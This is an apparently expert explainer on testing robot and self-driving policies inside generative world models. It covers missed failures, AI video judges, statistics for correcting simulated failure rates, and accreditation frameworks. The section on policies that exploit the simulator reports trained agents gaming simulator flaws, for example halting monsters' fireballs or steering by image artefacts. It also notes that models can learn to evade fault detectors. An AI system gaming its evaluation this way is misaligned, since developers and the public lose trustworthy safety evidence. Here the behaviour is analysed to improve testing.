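When a robot arm knocks over a glass in generated video, the policy may have moved badly, or the world model may have moved the glass into the arm's path. Comparing the simulated result with what the same policy would do in reality gives four cases:

| | Policy would succeed in reality | Policy would fail in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in simulation | Correct pass | Missed failure |
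| Fails in simulation | False alarm | Correct failure |

The researchers who built DreamTrue counted all four for their own world model and for Ctrl-World. Four policies each made 60 attempts at tasks in RoboTwin, which stood in for reality. Each world model then generated video from the same actions, and people judged whether the task had succeeded. *DreamTrue* reports these counts:

| World model | Correct passes | Missed failures | False alarms | Correct failures |
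|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 83 | 26 | 13 | 118 |
| DreamTrue | 85 | 12 | 11 | 132 |

Ctrl-World gave the wrong result in 39 of the 240 attempts. But its success rate was only 5 percentage points too high (45 percent instead of 40), because false successes and false failures partly cancelled out. DreamTrue's 23 errors cancelled out almost exactly.

False alarms are easier to find than missed failures. An engineer who sees a failure will watch the video, and may notice that a glass moved by itself or find that the accident doesn't happen with a real robot. A missed failure looks like any other pass, so nobody has a reason to investigate it.

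Engineers need to review simulated passes as well as failures, because correcting only the false alarms can make the simulated success rate less accurate. If they reviewed every simulated failure from Ctrl-World and changed the 13 false alarms to passes, the rate would rise to 51 percent, further from the true rate of 40 percent.

Telling the simulator's errors from the agent's becomes harder as policies improve. Suppose Ctrl-World made errors at the same rates when testing a policy that fails in 1 percent of real attempts. Out of 10,000 rollouts, it would show about 82 of the 100 real failures, along with 1,340 false alarms. Reviewing all of these would be tedious but possible. The other 18 failures would be among nearly 8,600 passes, and a random sample of 100 passes would have only a 19 percent chance of including one.

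A world model can correctly predict that a robot will fail but show the wrong cause. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a real robot dropped a cloth on the way to a basket, but the robot in the generated video tried to pick up the basket.

### Finding the cause of a failure

The easiest check is to repeat the rollout with different random noise. If the glass falls in one of 20 repeats, the cause may be an occasional flaw in the video or a rare but real accident. If it falls in all 20, chance is unlikely to be the cause, but the world model could be making the same mistake every time. Separately trained world models are less likely to make the same mistake. Oefinger and colleagues list disagreement between such models as a possible sign that a scene is unlike their training data.

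Chance also affects the reference results, though it explains only part of the world models' errors. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their RoboTwin runs, the rates of planning and execution failures changed by an average of 6 percentage points.

Engineers can also replay the policy's actions in a second simulator. This tests whether the first simulator responded correctly to the actions, but not whether errors in its images led the policy to choose them. Suppose a world model draws a pedestrian who shouldn't be there, and the policy swerves into a barrier. The same swerve will hit the barrier in any accurate simulator, so engineers could wrongly blame the policy. They therefore also need to let the policy drive in the second simulator, where the road is empty and it may carry straight on.

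The timing of a hallucination can also help show whether it caused a failure. For *PiL-World* (2026), three people watched generated robot videos and marked the first frame with an obvious hallucination, such as an object appearing from nowhere. If a glass falls in frame 40, a first hallucination in frame 60 didn't cause the fall, but one in frame 30 might have. A pass is also suspicious if a hallucination appears before the end of the task, because it may have helped the policy succeed.

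Software can do some of this inspection. In simulators that work from a map, a detector can check that every pedestrian on the map appears in the video. For robots, the DreamTrue researchers had people label faults in generated videos, including objects that vanished or appeared and objects that rose with the gripper even though it had missed them. They used 31,600 videos to train a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to recognise these faults. They then trained DreamTrue to generate videos in which the vision-language model found fewer faults.

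The test used 160 new action sequences, made by altering recorded robot movements. Human reviewers found object faults in 32 percent of DreamTrue's videos before this training and 3 percent after it. Faults in how the robot and objects interacted fell from 48 percent to 6 percent. Interaction fault rates in four other world models ranged from 7.5 to 54 percent, so some simulators need much more checking than others.

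The detector in *DreamTrue* receives only the video, not the commanded action. It can flag a glass that vanishes but would miss a plausible video of the wrong movement. A model trained to score well on a detector may also learn to make mistakes that the detector misses, so the detector's scores are weaker evidence for DreamTrue than for other models, and the human reviews are important.

The strongest check is to reproduce the simulated failure on hardware, as Google DeepMind did with its unsafe robot scenes. But a few successes on hardware don't prove that the simulator was wrong, because a robot that fails 30 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row.

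Wayve also rejects some of its synthetic tests, though rejections have fallen fivefold. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says GAIA-3's simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results in early studies. The fall in rejections doesn't confirm this, because looser standards could also cause it. The standards should apply equally to passes and failures, because engineers who look for faults only when the policy fails will remove false alarms but keep missed failures.

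### AI models as judges

People can't watch millions of rollouts, so many researchers use vision-language models to judge them. How reliable these judges are depends heavily on the question. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested four models on classifying the outcomes of 600 robot rollouts, including what went wrong. Their average accuracy ranged from 28 to 52 percent. When the gripper had touched nothing, the models often labeled it as having made contact and attempted a grasp. Gemini 3.1 made this error more than half the time. A judge with this fault couldn't reliably tell whether a gripper touched a person's hand or only came close.

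A model trained as a judge did much better on a different task. In *GigaWorld-1*, it scored more than 5,000 videos for overall quality, physical plausibility and how well they followed the instruction. Its scores matched people's 87.8 percent of the time and were two levels off in only 0.8 percent of cases. This is accurate enough to compare world models, but a judge that scores overall quality accurately can still miss a brief contact.

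AI judges can also consistently score too high. *RoboWorld* (2026) scored rollouts from 0 (irrelevant behaviour) to 5 (success). On about 100 rollouts that people also scored, the AI judge's average was about one point higher than theirs. It generally identified which policies did better, so its scores could help a developer choose between them. But if a policy must reach a set score to pass, an extra point can pass one that should have failed.

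The judge's instructions matter as well. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) told Gemini 3.1 Pro to penalise three faults: objects that move without being touched, objects that keep moving towards the goal after the robot lets go, and sudden jumps to a finished task. The judge saw all 81 frames and had to explain what caused the result before deciding whether the robot had succeeded. *WorldArena* gave its judge nearly opposite instructions, telling it to make allowances for visual hallucinations, such as deformed objects, and to compare the final frames with those of a reference recording.

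Suppose a gripper stops short of a cup, but the cup slides into the bowl anyway. The first judge should record a failure, while the second might record a success. Neither result is a fair measure of the policy, which might have reached again if the cup had stayed put. Testers could avoid this by letting the judge mark a rollout as invalid.

Using two judges helps. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models judge every video. The models agreed on 90.1 percent, and an expert decided the rest. When people checked a sample of the agreed verdicts, they accepted 97 percent. In the other 3 percent, both models had made the same mistake. A 3 percent error rate is small when measuring how often a robot completes a task, but too large for measuring something that happens once in 200 attempts.

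### Policies that exploit the simulator

A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, because training rewards anything that raises the score. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to survive as long as possible inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, but these didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to learn by adding more randomness to the model's predictions.

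Comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, had a similar problem with a simpler simulator. The simulator shifted and stretched recorded images to show what the camera would see if the car drifted from its path. This left visual flaws that revealed how far the car had drifted, and the policy learned to steer by them. Real camera images have no such flaws, so on the road the policy always behaved as if it were on the ideal path and never corrected its mistakes.

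In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) limited the information that reached the policy to about 700 bits to leave little room for details about the simulator's flaws. They also tested their policies in a separate simulator, MetaDrive, and on real roads.

Comma.ai has since trained a policy entirely inside a world model with 2 billion parameters. In the release notes, *openpilot 0.11*, the company argues that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. It reports no test of this claim, and the monster game is a counterexample. The part of Ha and Schmidhuber's agent that chose its moves had only about a thousand parameters, while the world model it exploited had more than a million. That agent could read the world model's internal memory, which made cheating easier, but a small policy may need only one exploitable flaw to cheat.

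Developers can exploit a simulator's errors by accident even if they never train a policy in it. Suppose they test ten equally good versions of a policy, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest score will be about 7.7 points too high. Developers who keep choosing the highest score will favour versions that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. A fresh test on real hardware can correct the inflated score.

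### When the policy and simulator share a model

A policy and a simulator can also have the same blind spots because they learned from the same data. The chance of a missed failure in a scene is:

P(missed failure) = P(policy fails) × P(simulator hides the failure | policy fails)

Suppose a policy fails to notice a cyclist in 2 percent of scenes, and the simulator hides such failures in 5 percent of scenes. If the two problems are unrelated, testers will miss 5 percent of the policy's failures. But if both systems learned from footage with few cyclists at dusk, the simulator's bad scenes might include every scene in which the policy fails. Testers would then miss all the failures, even though the simulator's error rate was still 5 percent.

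NVIDIA's driving policy built from OmniDreams started from the same video model as the simulator and was trained on many of the same recordings. Both also use compressed video, so compression could remove a distant pedestrian from both the simulator's images and the policy's input. However, the policy has a second image encoder, which gives it another chance to detect the pedestrian.

This policy also ranked first in NuRec, which doesn't use the OmniDreams model, so it's unlikely that the policy ranked first in OmniDreams only because it shares a model with that simulator. NVIDIA also left the policy's training scenes out of the test, so the policy wasn't simply repeating what it had learned about them.

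The policy could still have an advantage in OmniDreams. For example, if its incident rate were 1 percentage point lower than a rival's in NuRec and 3 points lower in OmniDreams, it would rank first in both, but 2 points of its OmniDreams lead might come from the shared model. The sizes of the leads are therefore more informative than the rankings.

NuRec can expose some shared blind spots, because it redraws a recorded pedestrian even if OmniDreams would have left her out. It can't expose blind spots involving events that nobody recorded, or errors in the traffic and physics software that both tests in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* used.

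NVIDIA sees promise in training one model to both generate video and drive. This could produce better policies, but the policy and simulator would share even more blind spots. To find those shared blind spots, testers would need real drives or a simulator built from a different model and different recordings.

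## Estimating a real failure rate from simulated tests

Even a simulator with no errors couldn't by itself give a policy's failure rate on real roads, because testers choose the scenes. The real rate also depends on how often a car meets each one:

failure rate = Σᵢ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often scenario i occurs per mile, and pᵢ is the probability that the policy fails in it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) uses the same sum to count failures per scenario instead of per mile.

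Generated tests can estimate only pᵢ. Suppose we estimate that cars encounter a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vans once per million miles, and the policy hits the pedestrian 2 percent of the time. That gives 2 failures per 100 million miles. If the true encounter rate is once per 100,000 miles, the policy causes 20 failures over the same distance. A million rollouts might measure the 2 percent almost exactly, but the estimated failure rate would still be too low by a factor of ten.

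### How often each scene occurs

Test fleets can estimate f by counting encounters, which are much more common than failures. In this example, a fleet encounters the pedestrian 50 times for every time it would hit her. Estimating f to within about 20 percent takes 96 encounters, which a fleet would record in 96 million miles. Recording 96 failures would take 4.8 billion miles. Cars with human drivers can also record these encounters.

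How often the rarest scenes occur remains uncertain. If a fleet meets a certain kind of flood four times in 200 million miles, the best estimate is 2 per 100 million miles, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 5, and more simulation can't narrow it. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a way to use scenario tests to decide whether a vehicle passes, but it takes the frequency of each scenario as given.

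Scenario frequencies also change with new roads and roadworks, as Zhao and colleagues mention, and with the driving policy itself. A car whose policy slows down beside parked vans will seldom be 15 metres from a pedestrian while travelling at 13 metres per second. If a test starts in that situation, the tester needs its frequency under this version of the policy, because the frequency for human drivers could be far too high. The sum also leaves out any scenario that nobody listed.

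Developers who don't know how often each scene occurs can spend their time on the wrong faults. Suppose one fault causes a crash 1 percent of the time in a scene that occurs once per 100,000 miles, and another causes a crash every time in a scene that occurs once per billion miles. A search for dangerous scenes would probably find the second fault sooner, but fixing it would only reduce the combined crash rate from 10.1 to 10 per 100 million miles. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 percent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

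### Making dangerous scenes more common

When a simulator produces events as often as they happen in real traffic, most rollouts are uneventful. If a pedestrian steps out in one of every 1,000 rollouts, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2 percent of those, then 10,000 rollouts would contain about ten such pedestrians and probably no collision.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous scene more common and then reduces the weight of each failure to compensate:

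estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σⱼ wⱼ yⱼ

In this formula, yⱼ is 1 if the policy fails in rollout j and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is the scene's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. If the tester makes the pedestrian step out in half the rollouts, each of those rollouts has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. Ten thousand rollouts then produce about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 2 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 5 million rollouts to produce as many collisions.

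*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha et al., 2018) applied this method to highway driving, estimating the natural probabilities from public recordings of American highway traffic. The ideal test distribution would generate only failures, but building it requires already knowing the failure rate. The program instead ran batches of rollouts and repeatedly shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those in the most dangerous rollouts. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling.

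*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) converts a simulated rate into a rate per mile. The car under test came within a tenth of a second of a collision in about one of every 10,000 simulations. Each simulation covered about 200 metres, so the rate is about one event per 1,250 miles. The accuracy of this figure depends on how closely the simulated stretches match real roads, and the paper attaches strong caveats to any comparison with real driving records.

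The weights can also make an estimate unstable. If a tester influences a rollout at several steps, the rollout's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Twenty steps that are each half as likely in the test as in reality give a weight of about a million, so one such failure could dominate the estimate. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a small network to pick out scenarios likely to make a robot fail. They also give every scenario some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for scenarios that the test never includes. They can calculate the weights because each choice comes from a known list, such as 10,000 patches of terrain for a four-legged robot or 1,331 pushes on a robot arm.

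A text prompt has no natural probability of this kind. "A flooded road at night" could mean anything from a puddle to a river, and the video model determines the depth. Adding "with a van stalled in the water" makes the scene rarer, but nobody knows by how much. The model's probabilities describe which videos are likely given a prompt, not how often real roads match the prompt. They also reflect the training data, and NVIDIA, for example, deliberately gave rare situations extra weight in its data.

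*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) states that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have the reference probabilities that importance sampling needs, so it uses a learned generative model as the reference. The resulting probabilities apply to real roads only if the model produces conditions as often as they occur there. A tester could avoid some of this difficulty by specifying measurable quantities, such as water depth and speed limit, and taking their frequencies from weather and road records. The prompt would then control only the scene's appearance.

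### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Testers also have to correct p for the simulator's errors. The Veo robot simulator, for example, predicted success rates that were too low. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that predictions from edited images were off by an average of less than 19 percentage points over twelve changed conditions. Such predictions can show which conditions hurt a policy most, but they are not precise enough to show whether it fails 2 percent or 5 percent of the time.

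The usual correction requires some trials in which the policy faces the same scene in reality and in simulation. The average difference between the two results estimates the simulator's bias:

corrected rate = simulated rate in further rollouts + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a tester runs each of 100 scenes twice, once on a test track with a pedestrian dummy and once in simulation. The policy fails in 5 of the real runs and 9 of the simulated ones, and 4 scenes produce failures in both. It then fails in 8 percent of 10,000 further simulations. The simulated failure rate was 4 percentage points too high in the paired runs (9 − 5), so the corrected rate is 8 − 4 = 4 percent.

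This correction makes the estimate less certain. The real-minus-simulated difference is +1 in one pair, −1 in five and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.06 − 0.04² = 0.0584. The standard error is √(0.0584 / 100), or about 2.4 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone give a rate of 5 percent with a standard error of 2.2 points. Adding ten thousand simulations therefore makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the real trials alone, because the simulator's false alarms add more noise than its correct predictions remove.

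A weight β fixes this by limiting the simulator's influence:

corrected rate = real rate + β × (simulated rate in further rollouts − simulated rate in the pairs)

With β = 1 this is the plain correction, and with β = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best weight is approximately the covariance of the real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated ones:

β = (0.04 − 0.05 × 0.09) / (0.09 × 0.91) ≈ 0.43

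This number is the 43-point difference between the policy's real failure rate in scenes where it failed in simulation (4 of 9, or 44 percent) and in scenes where it passed (1 of 91, or 1 percent). The simulated failure rate was 1 point lower in the further simulations than in the pairs, so the tester lowers the estimate of the real rate by 0.43 points, to about 4.6 percent. The standard error falls to 1.8 points.

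The 95 percent interval for the failure rate still runs from roughly 1 to 8 percent. If cars meet this scene once per million miles, that means roughly 1 to 8 failures per 100 million miles, before allowing for uncertainty about how often they meet it.

### The most that simulation can add

More simulations would barely improve this result, because the 100 pairs limit its accuracy. Let R and S be the real and simulated results of one trial, with standard deviations σR and σS, and let ρ be the correlation between them. With n pairs and unlimited further simulation, the variance of the corrected rate is:

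(1/n) × (σR² − 2βρσRσS + β²σS²)

It is smallest when β = ρσR / σS, which leaves:

(1 − ρ²) × σR² / n

Running m real trials and no simulations would give a variance of σR² / m. The two variances are equal when m = n / (1 − ρ²), so simulation can multiply the effective number of real trials by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). In the example, ρ is 0.57, so the 100 real trials are equivalent to at most 148. Making them equivalent to 1,000 would require a correlation of about 0.95.

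The formula needs the correlation between individual trials of the policy under test, not the correlation between policy averages that most studies publish. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a correlation of 0.983 between policy averages. Putting that into the formula would suggest that each real trial paired with a simulated one was as informative as 30 real trials alone. But if a simulator matched every policy's failure rate and put the failures in random scenes, the correlation would be close to 1 between policy averages and zero between individual trials of one policy, so pairing its trials with real ones would not improve the estimate.

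Results for individual trials are much weaker. *WorldLine* (2026) compares how well several video simulators predict whether single robot attempts succeed, and the best was right 74 percent of the time. If half the attempts succeeded in reality and half succeeded in simulation, that accuracy would correspond to a correlation of 0.48. Each real trial supplemented by simulation would then be worth at most 1.3 real trials alone.

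The counts of correct and incorrect verdicts in *DreamTrue* imply that simulated and real outcomes have a correlation of 0.80 for DreamTrue and 0.67 for Ctrl-World. At those correlations, adding simulated tests makes each real trial as informative as at most 2.8 real trials with DreamTrue and 1.8 with Ctrl-World. These figures are probably too high, because the counts pool four policies and tasks of different difficulty, and the "real" outcomes came from a physics-based simulator.

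Averaging repeated simulations of each trial can raise the correlation between simulated and real results, because chance partly determines the outcome of a single rollout. Chance also affects the real result, and averaging more simulations cannot remove that effect.

### Savings in practice

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested the plain correction on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. They photographed about 120 real objects, turned each photograph into a 3D model and recreated the scenes in ManiSkill3, a physics-based simulator. For each real attempt, they averaged several simulated attempts from slightly different starting positions to get a steadier prediction. Each trial received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object.

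| Policy and starting positions | Average real score | Correlation between paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato | 0.25 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose policy π₀, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | 0.98 | −0.05 | None |

Each result used 60 pairs. For the tomato policy, 700 further simulations reduced the width of the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers used intervals that remain valid for small samples, which probably explains why the gains are smaller than the correlations alone would allow. When they tried a more approximate method with a fitted weight, its intervals missed the true average more often as they added simulations.

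The last row is the most relevant to safety. Once π₀ almost always succeeded, its few failures were unrelated to the simulated ones. The differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did, and simulation didn't help estimate the real failure rate.

The correction also assumes that the paired scenes and the additional simulations come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues had to take their additional objects from a different collection. In simulation, π₀ averaged 0.77 on those objects and 0.82 on the paired ones. If the additional objects were simply harder, the correction would wrongly lower the estimate of real performance by about 5 points. This is a bigger problem for generated scenes, because pairs recorded on dry roads are little help in estimating the simulator's bias in a flood.

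*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, reports much larger savings for self-driving cars. The researchers compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes, using the same driving policy in both. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle in 138 such pairs at intersections, then added 781 more simulations. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9 percent, making it as precise as an estimate from 807 real drives. The number of simulations was the main constraint, since even a perfect simulator would only have matched the precision of 138 + 781 = 919 real drives.

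These savings apply to estimating an average distance, which is much easier to predict than a failure rate because every drive provides a measurement and the recorded scene largely determines where the other vehicles are. The researchers also did not use a generative simulator, so the correlation they found may not carry over to generated traffic.

Their test with a four-legged robot was much less successful. The correlation between real and simulated errors in its speed was 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3 percent. Luo and colleagues then used some of the 200 pairs to train a program that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. That raised the correlation to about 0.6, but it left fewer pairs for the estimate, and the overall reduction in variance was about 6 percent.

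### When no real failure appears

Simulation adds less as failures become rarer. For rare failures, approximately:

ρ² ≈ (share of real failures that also fail in simulation) × (share of simulated failures that are real)

Suppose the simulator from the dummy example keeps showing 80 percent of real failures and keeps raising a false alarm in 5.3 percent of the scenes that would go well. As the policy improves, false alarms make up more and more of the simulated failures:

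| Real failure rate | Correlation | Most that 100 real trials can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.57 | 148 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 111 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 101 |

At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, 100 real trials have a 90 percent chance of containing no failures. If none fails, the tester can't estimate the correlation, because the real results don't vary. The weighted method then gives a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero, which is absurd. The plain correction subtracts one simulated rate from another, so its answer can be negative. The tester can safely conclude only that the real failure rate in such scenes is probably below 3 percent, the same bound that 100 trials without a failure would give without a simulator.

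Checking that the real and simulated rates agree doesn't solve this problem. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, near misses occur in 17 of 500 real scenarios and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones. Their test requires 95 percent confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, and these results give only 83 percent, so the simulator fails. But if a policy crashed once in 10,000 scenarios, a simulator that could never show a crash would probably pass, because the 500 real scenarios would probably contain no crash either.

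In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng give more weight to real trials whose results their simulators can predict well. The simulators don't have to resemble the robot closely. In a test on a real robot arm, this weighting gave a more accurate estimate of how precisely the arm placed objects than a simple average did. But if every real trial is a pass, any weighted average of the results still gives a failure rate of zero.

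Testers can estimate the failure rate more precisely from a fixed number of real trials by using simulation results to choose which scenes to test. The 1 / (1 − ρ²) limit assumes that the pairs are a random sample. In the dummy example, the tester could run the 10,000 simulations first, then run 30 real trials on scenes that failed in simulation and 70 on scenes that passed. Weighting each group's real failure rate by its share of all the scenes would reduce the standard error from 1.8 points to about 1.4.

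Using nearly all the real trials on scenes where the policy failed in simulation would leave the failures that simulation missed unmeasured. Even if the policy succeeded in all 70 real trials of scenes it had passed in simulation, it could still fail in about 4 percent of such scenes.

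## When a simulated result counts as safety evidence

Companies have far more simulated results than real trials, so someone must decide which simulated results to rely on and for what. For conventional simulators, engineers make that decision through verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A), a procedure much older than generative video.

### Accrediting a conventional simulator

Suppose a car maker wants to use a physics-based simulator for emergency braking tests. Verification establishes that the program does what its designers specified. For example, if they specified a braking formula with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a simulated car braking from 15 metres per second should stop in 16.4 metres. Validation compares the simulator with reality, for example by braking a real car on a dry track and measuring how far it travels. Accreditation is the formal decision to accept the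 simulator for a stated use, such as braking on dry, straight roads at up to 20 metres per second.

The stated use determines how accurate the simulator has to be, since close cases need much better physics than easy ones. Oefinger and colleagues, the Munich group that compared Vista and Epona, borrow this principle from VV&A. They also borrow from ISO 21448 and related standards for scenario tests the principle that developers must declare the conditions under which their claims hold and treat anything outside them as a source of risk.

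Although both principles apply to a learned simulator, engineers can verify little of it. They can check that the software passes steering commands to the network in the right units, but they have no specification for which image should come next.

Engineers can still validate a video model against real tests, but they can infer less from each one. If the braking formula matches track tests at 10 and 20 metres per second, they have good reason to trust it at 15. A video model might copy the nearest training example, as Kang's models did with moving balls, so engineers need real tests at more speeds and on more surfaces. They also need to repeat the tests after retraining the model, because retraining can change its response to any command.

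Oefinger and colleagues go further and call a generative simulator's sim-to-real gap immeasurable, because no recording exists of the futures it generates. This is true of events that testers can't stage, such as a tornado, but they can stage an encounter with a pedestrian dummy on a track and measure the gap there, as in the paired trials described earlier. Programmed physics doesn't guarantee a pass either, as the violation rates in *MANIGUARD* showed.

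### The Munich ladder

The Munich group proposes five levels of evidence for generative simulators. A simulator has to satisfy each level before it can claim the next.

| Level | What a tester may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | Nothing about the policy | Coherent, stable video |
| L1: action-robust | The generated world responds to the policy's actions | Different commands produce correspondingly different rollouts |
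| L2: envelope-declared | Verdicts hold within stated conditions and durations | Reactions that match measured reality, a limit on rollout length, and a detector that refuses anything outside |
| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can trace a failure at or beyond the boundary to the simulator or the policy | Known signs of simulator failure and a procedure for separating the two causes |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

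L0 is pass or fail, so a model gets no extra credit for a better FVD. L1 is also easy to pass. In the group's trial, a model passed if it performed the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than the one time in eight expected by chance. With 400 clips, a score of about 16 percent would be enough. Vista passed even though it performed only one command in three correctly.

The requirements are much harder to meet at L2, and the group's own trial covers only part of that level. The researchers measured how long each model kept to the commanded path. They did not compare the generated reactions with those of real cars or build a detector to refuse unfamiliar scenes. They write that more computing power would not get them further, because they lack data, methods and comparisons with reality.

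For L3, they suggest checking the attribution procedure against records of real failures, such as times when a safety driver had to take over, but such records are scarce. Also, because the procedure begins only when a rollout fails, it would never examine failures that the simulation missed.

L4 requires a correlation but sets no minimum value and doesn't specify which outcomes it must cover. L4 evidence is useful for safety only if it covers the particular verdict a company wants to rely on, not just task success.

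The fixed order is also debatable, and the ladder may work better as a checklist. Google DeepMind's comparison of its Veo simulator with physical robots is the kind of evidence L4 requires. A simulator with that evidence but no detector for unfamiliar scenes would remain at L1, below a simulator that had a detector but had never predicted the result of a real trial. Oefinger and colleagues present the ladder as a first proposal and say they have not yet established whether its levels are sufficient or in the right order.

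### Policing the envelope

The designers of a conventional simulator decide which scenes it should handle, but a learned simulator's limits depend on its training data, so nobody can simply look them up. The Munich group suggests two ways to detect a scene outside those limits.

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from examples. The tester chooses a score for how unusual a scene is, such as its distance from the nearest training scene in a network's features, and calculates it for n scenes known to lie inside the envelope. The detector then refuses any new scene whose score exceeds the r-th smallest of these, where:

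r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the share of acceptable scenes that the tester is willing to reject by mistake. With 199 scenes and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 190th smallest score. A new scene from the same source will score above it at most 5 percent of the time, however the scores are distributed.

This guarantee limits false refusals but not how many floods the detector accepts. A detector that scored every scene at random would satisfy it and still accept 95 percent of floods. The tester can find out whether a score works only by trying it on unfamiliar scenes, such as snow or floods deliberately left out of the training data.

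The guarantee also assumes that the new scenes come from the same source as the examples. A new policy may break this assumption by driving closer to other cars or steering harder, so the score has to cover actions as well as images.

In closed-loop tests, the detector's false alarms also accumulate over a rollout. A 20-second rollout in the four-camera OmniDreams has about 37 chunks. If the detector wrongly rejected 5 percent of acceptable chunks, independently, it would interrupt 85 percent of acceptable rollouts. Testers can avoid this by scoring each rollout by its highest chunk score and setting the threshold from complete rollouts.

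The alternative is to train several world models separately and reject a scene when their predictions disagree. Suppose five models predict that a braking car will stop after 16 to 17 metres on dry asphalt, but after 17 to 33 metres on loose gravel. The spread on gravel is a good reason to reject that scene. The Munich group calls this method a heuristic because it carries no guarantee. Models trained on the same recordings may agree on a wrong prediction. Training and running five large video models is also expensive.

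Neither method is ready for general use. According to Oefinger and colleagues, there is no protocol yet for defining a training envelope and reliably detecting departures from it across different kinds of robot.

Even with a perfect detector, the results could mislead if testers discarded the scenes it rejected. Suppose they request 1,000 dangerous scenes, the detector rejects 600, and the policy passes 392 of the remaining 400. The 98 percent pass rate doesn't cover the 600 rejected scenes, which are probably stranger and harder, so the results should list them as untested.

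### Do the rare events lie outside the envelope?

Developers want generative simulators for events they can't record, but a strict detector would reject many of those events. This objection to strict detectors seems right for tornadoes, and a car's safe passage through a generated tornado can't count as evidence that it would survive a real one.

But many rare failures begin in ordinary scenes. A driving policy may detect a pedestrian too late even on a dry street in good light. The street resembles the world model's training data, and code can set the pedestrian's position. Other dangerous scenes combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, such as the one Waymo's software handled badly, a construction zone with another hazard nearby. Kang's results with new combinations of objects are somewhat encouraging, but a tester would still have to check a sample of such scenes against reality.

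Developers can also widen the range of conditions in which a simulated result counts as evidence by collecting real-world data for the conditions they lack. For example, they could flood a test road to a measured depth and have a car approach the water at 40 miles per hour.

Outside the conditions for which a simulator has been validated, a simulated failure can still be useful if testers can reproduce it physically with props, as Google DeepMind did. The simulator doesn't need to be accredited first, because the evidence comes from the physical trial. A simulated pass in an unfamiliar scene is less useful because it doesn't give testers a specific failure to reproduce.

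### Proving safety inside a world model

Running more rollouts never covers every starting position. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates everything that could happen from a whole range of starting positions.

Their world model replaces only the camera. It turns the position and speed of an object into an image, always the same image for the same values, and programmed equations calculate the movement. If Rₜ is the set of states the system could be in at step t, the next set is:

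Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ, C(g(Rₜ)))

Here g is the world model, C is the controller that reads its images, and f is the programmed motion. The software can't calculate these sets exactly, so it calculates larger ones that are certain to contain them. If the final set lies entirely within the goal, the controller succeeds from every starting position in the range. Random variation in the images would enlarge the sets at every step, so the researchers removed it.

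A proof of this kind applies to the generated images. To extend it to the original system, Geng and colleagues ran pairs of trials, one with generated images and one with original images, and recorded the largest difference between the two paths in each pair. They then used conformal prediction to calculate a margin from these differences that should cover 95 percent of new trials, and enlarged the final set by that margin.

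The effect of this step varied greatly among three simple control problems. The share of successful starting regions that the method could certify fell only from 96 to 94 percent when a small car had to climb a hill, but from 85 to 13 percent when a cart had to balance a pole. The pole may tilt by at most 0.21 radians, and the margin used up 0.09 of that. The "real" images were also computer graphics, so even the extended guarantee does not cover a physical camera.

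A later version of the work, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, adds a car braking system. After 800 seconds of computation, the method had no answer for 56 percent of the starting conditions. The researchers say in this version that their certificates hold only for the system with the generated camera and leave transfer to the real world for future work.

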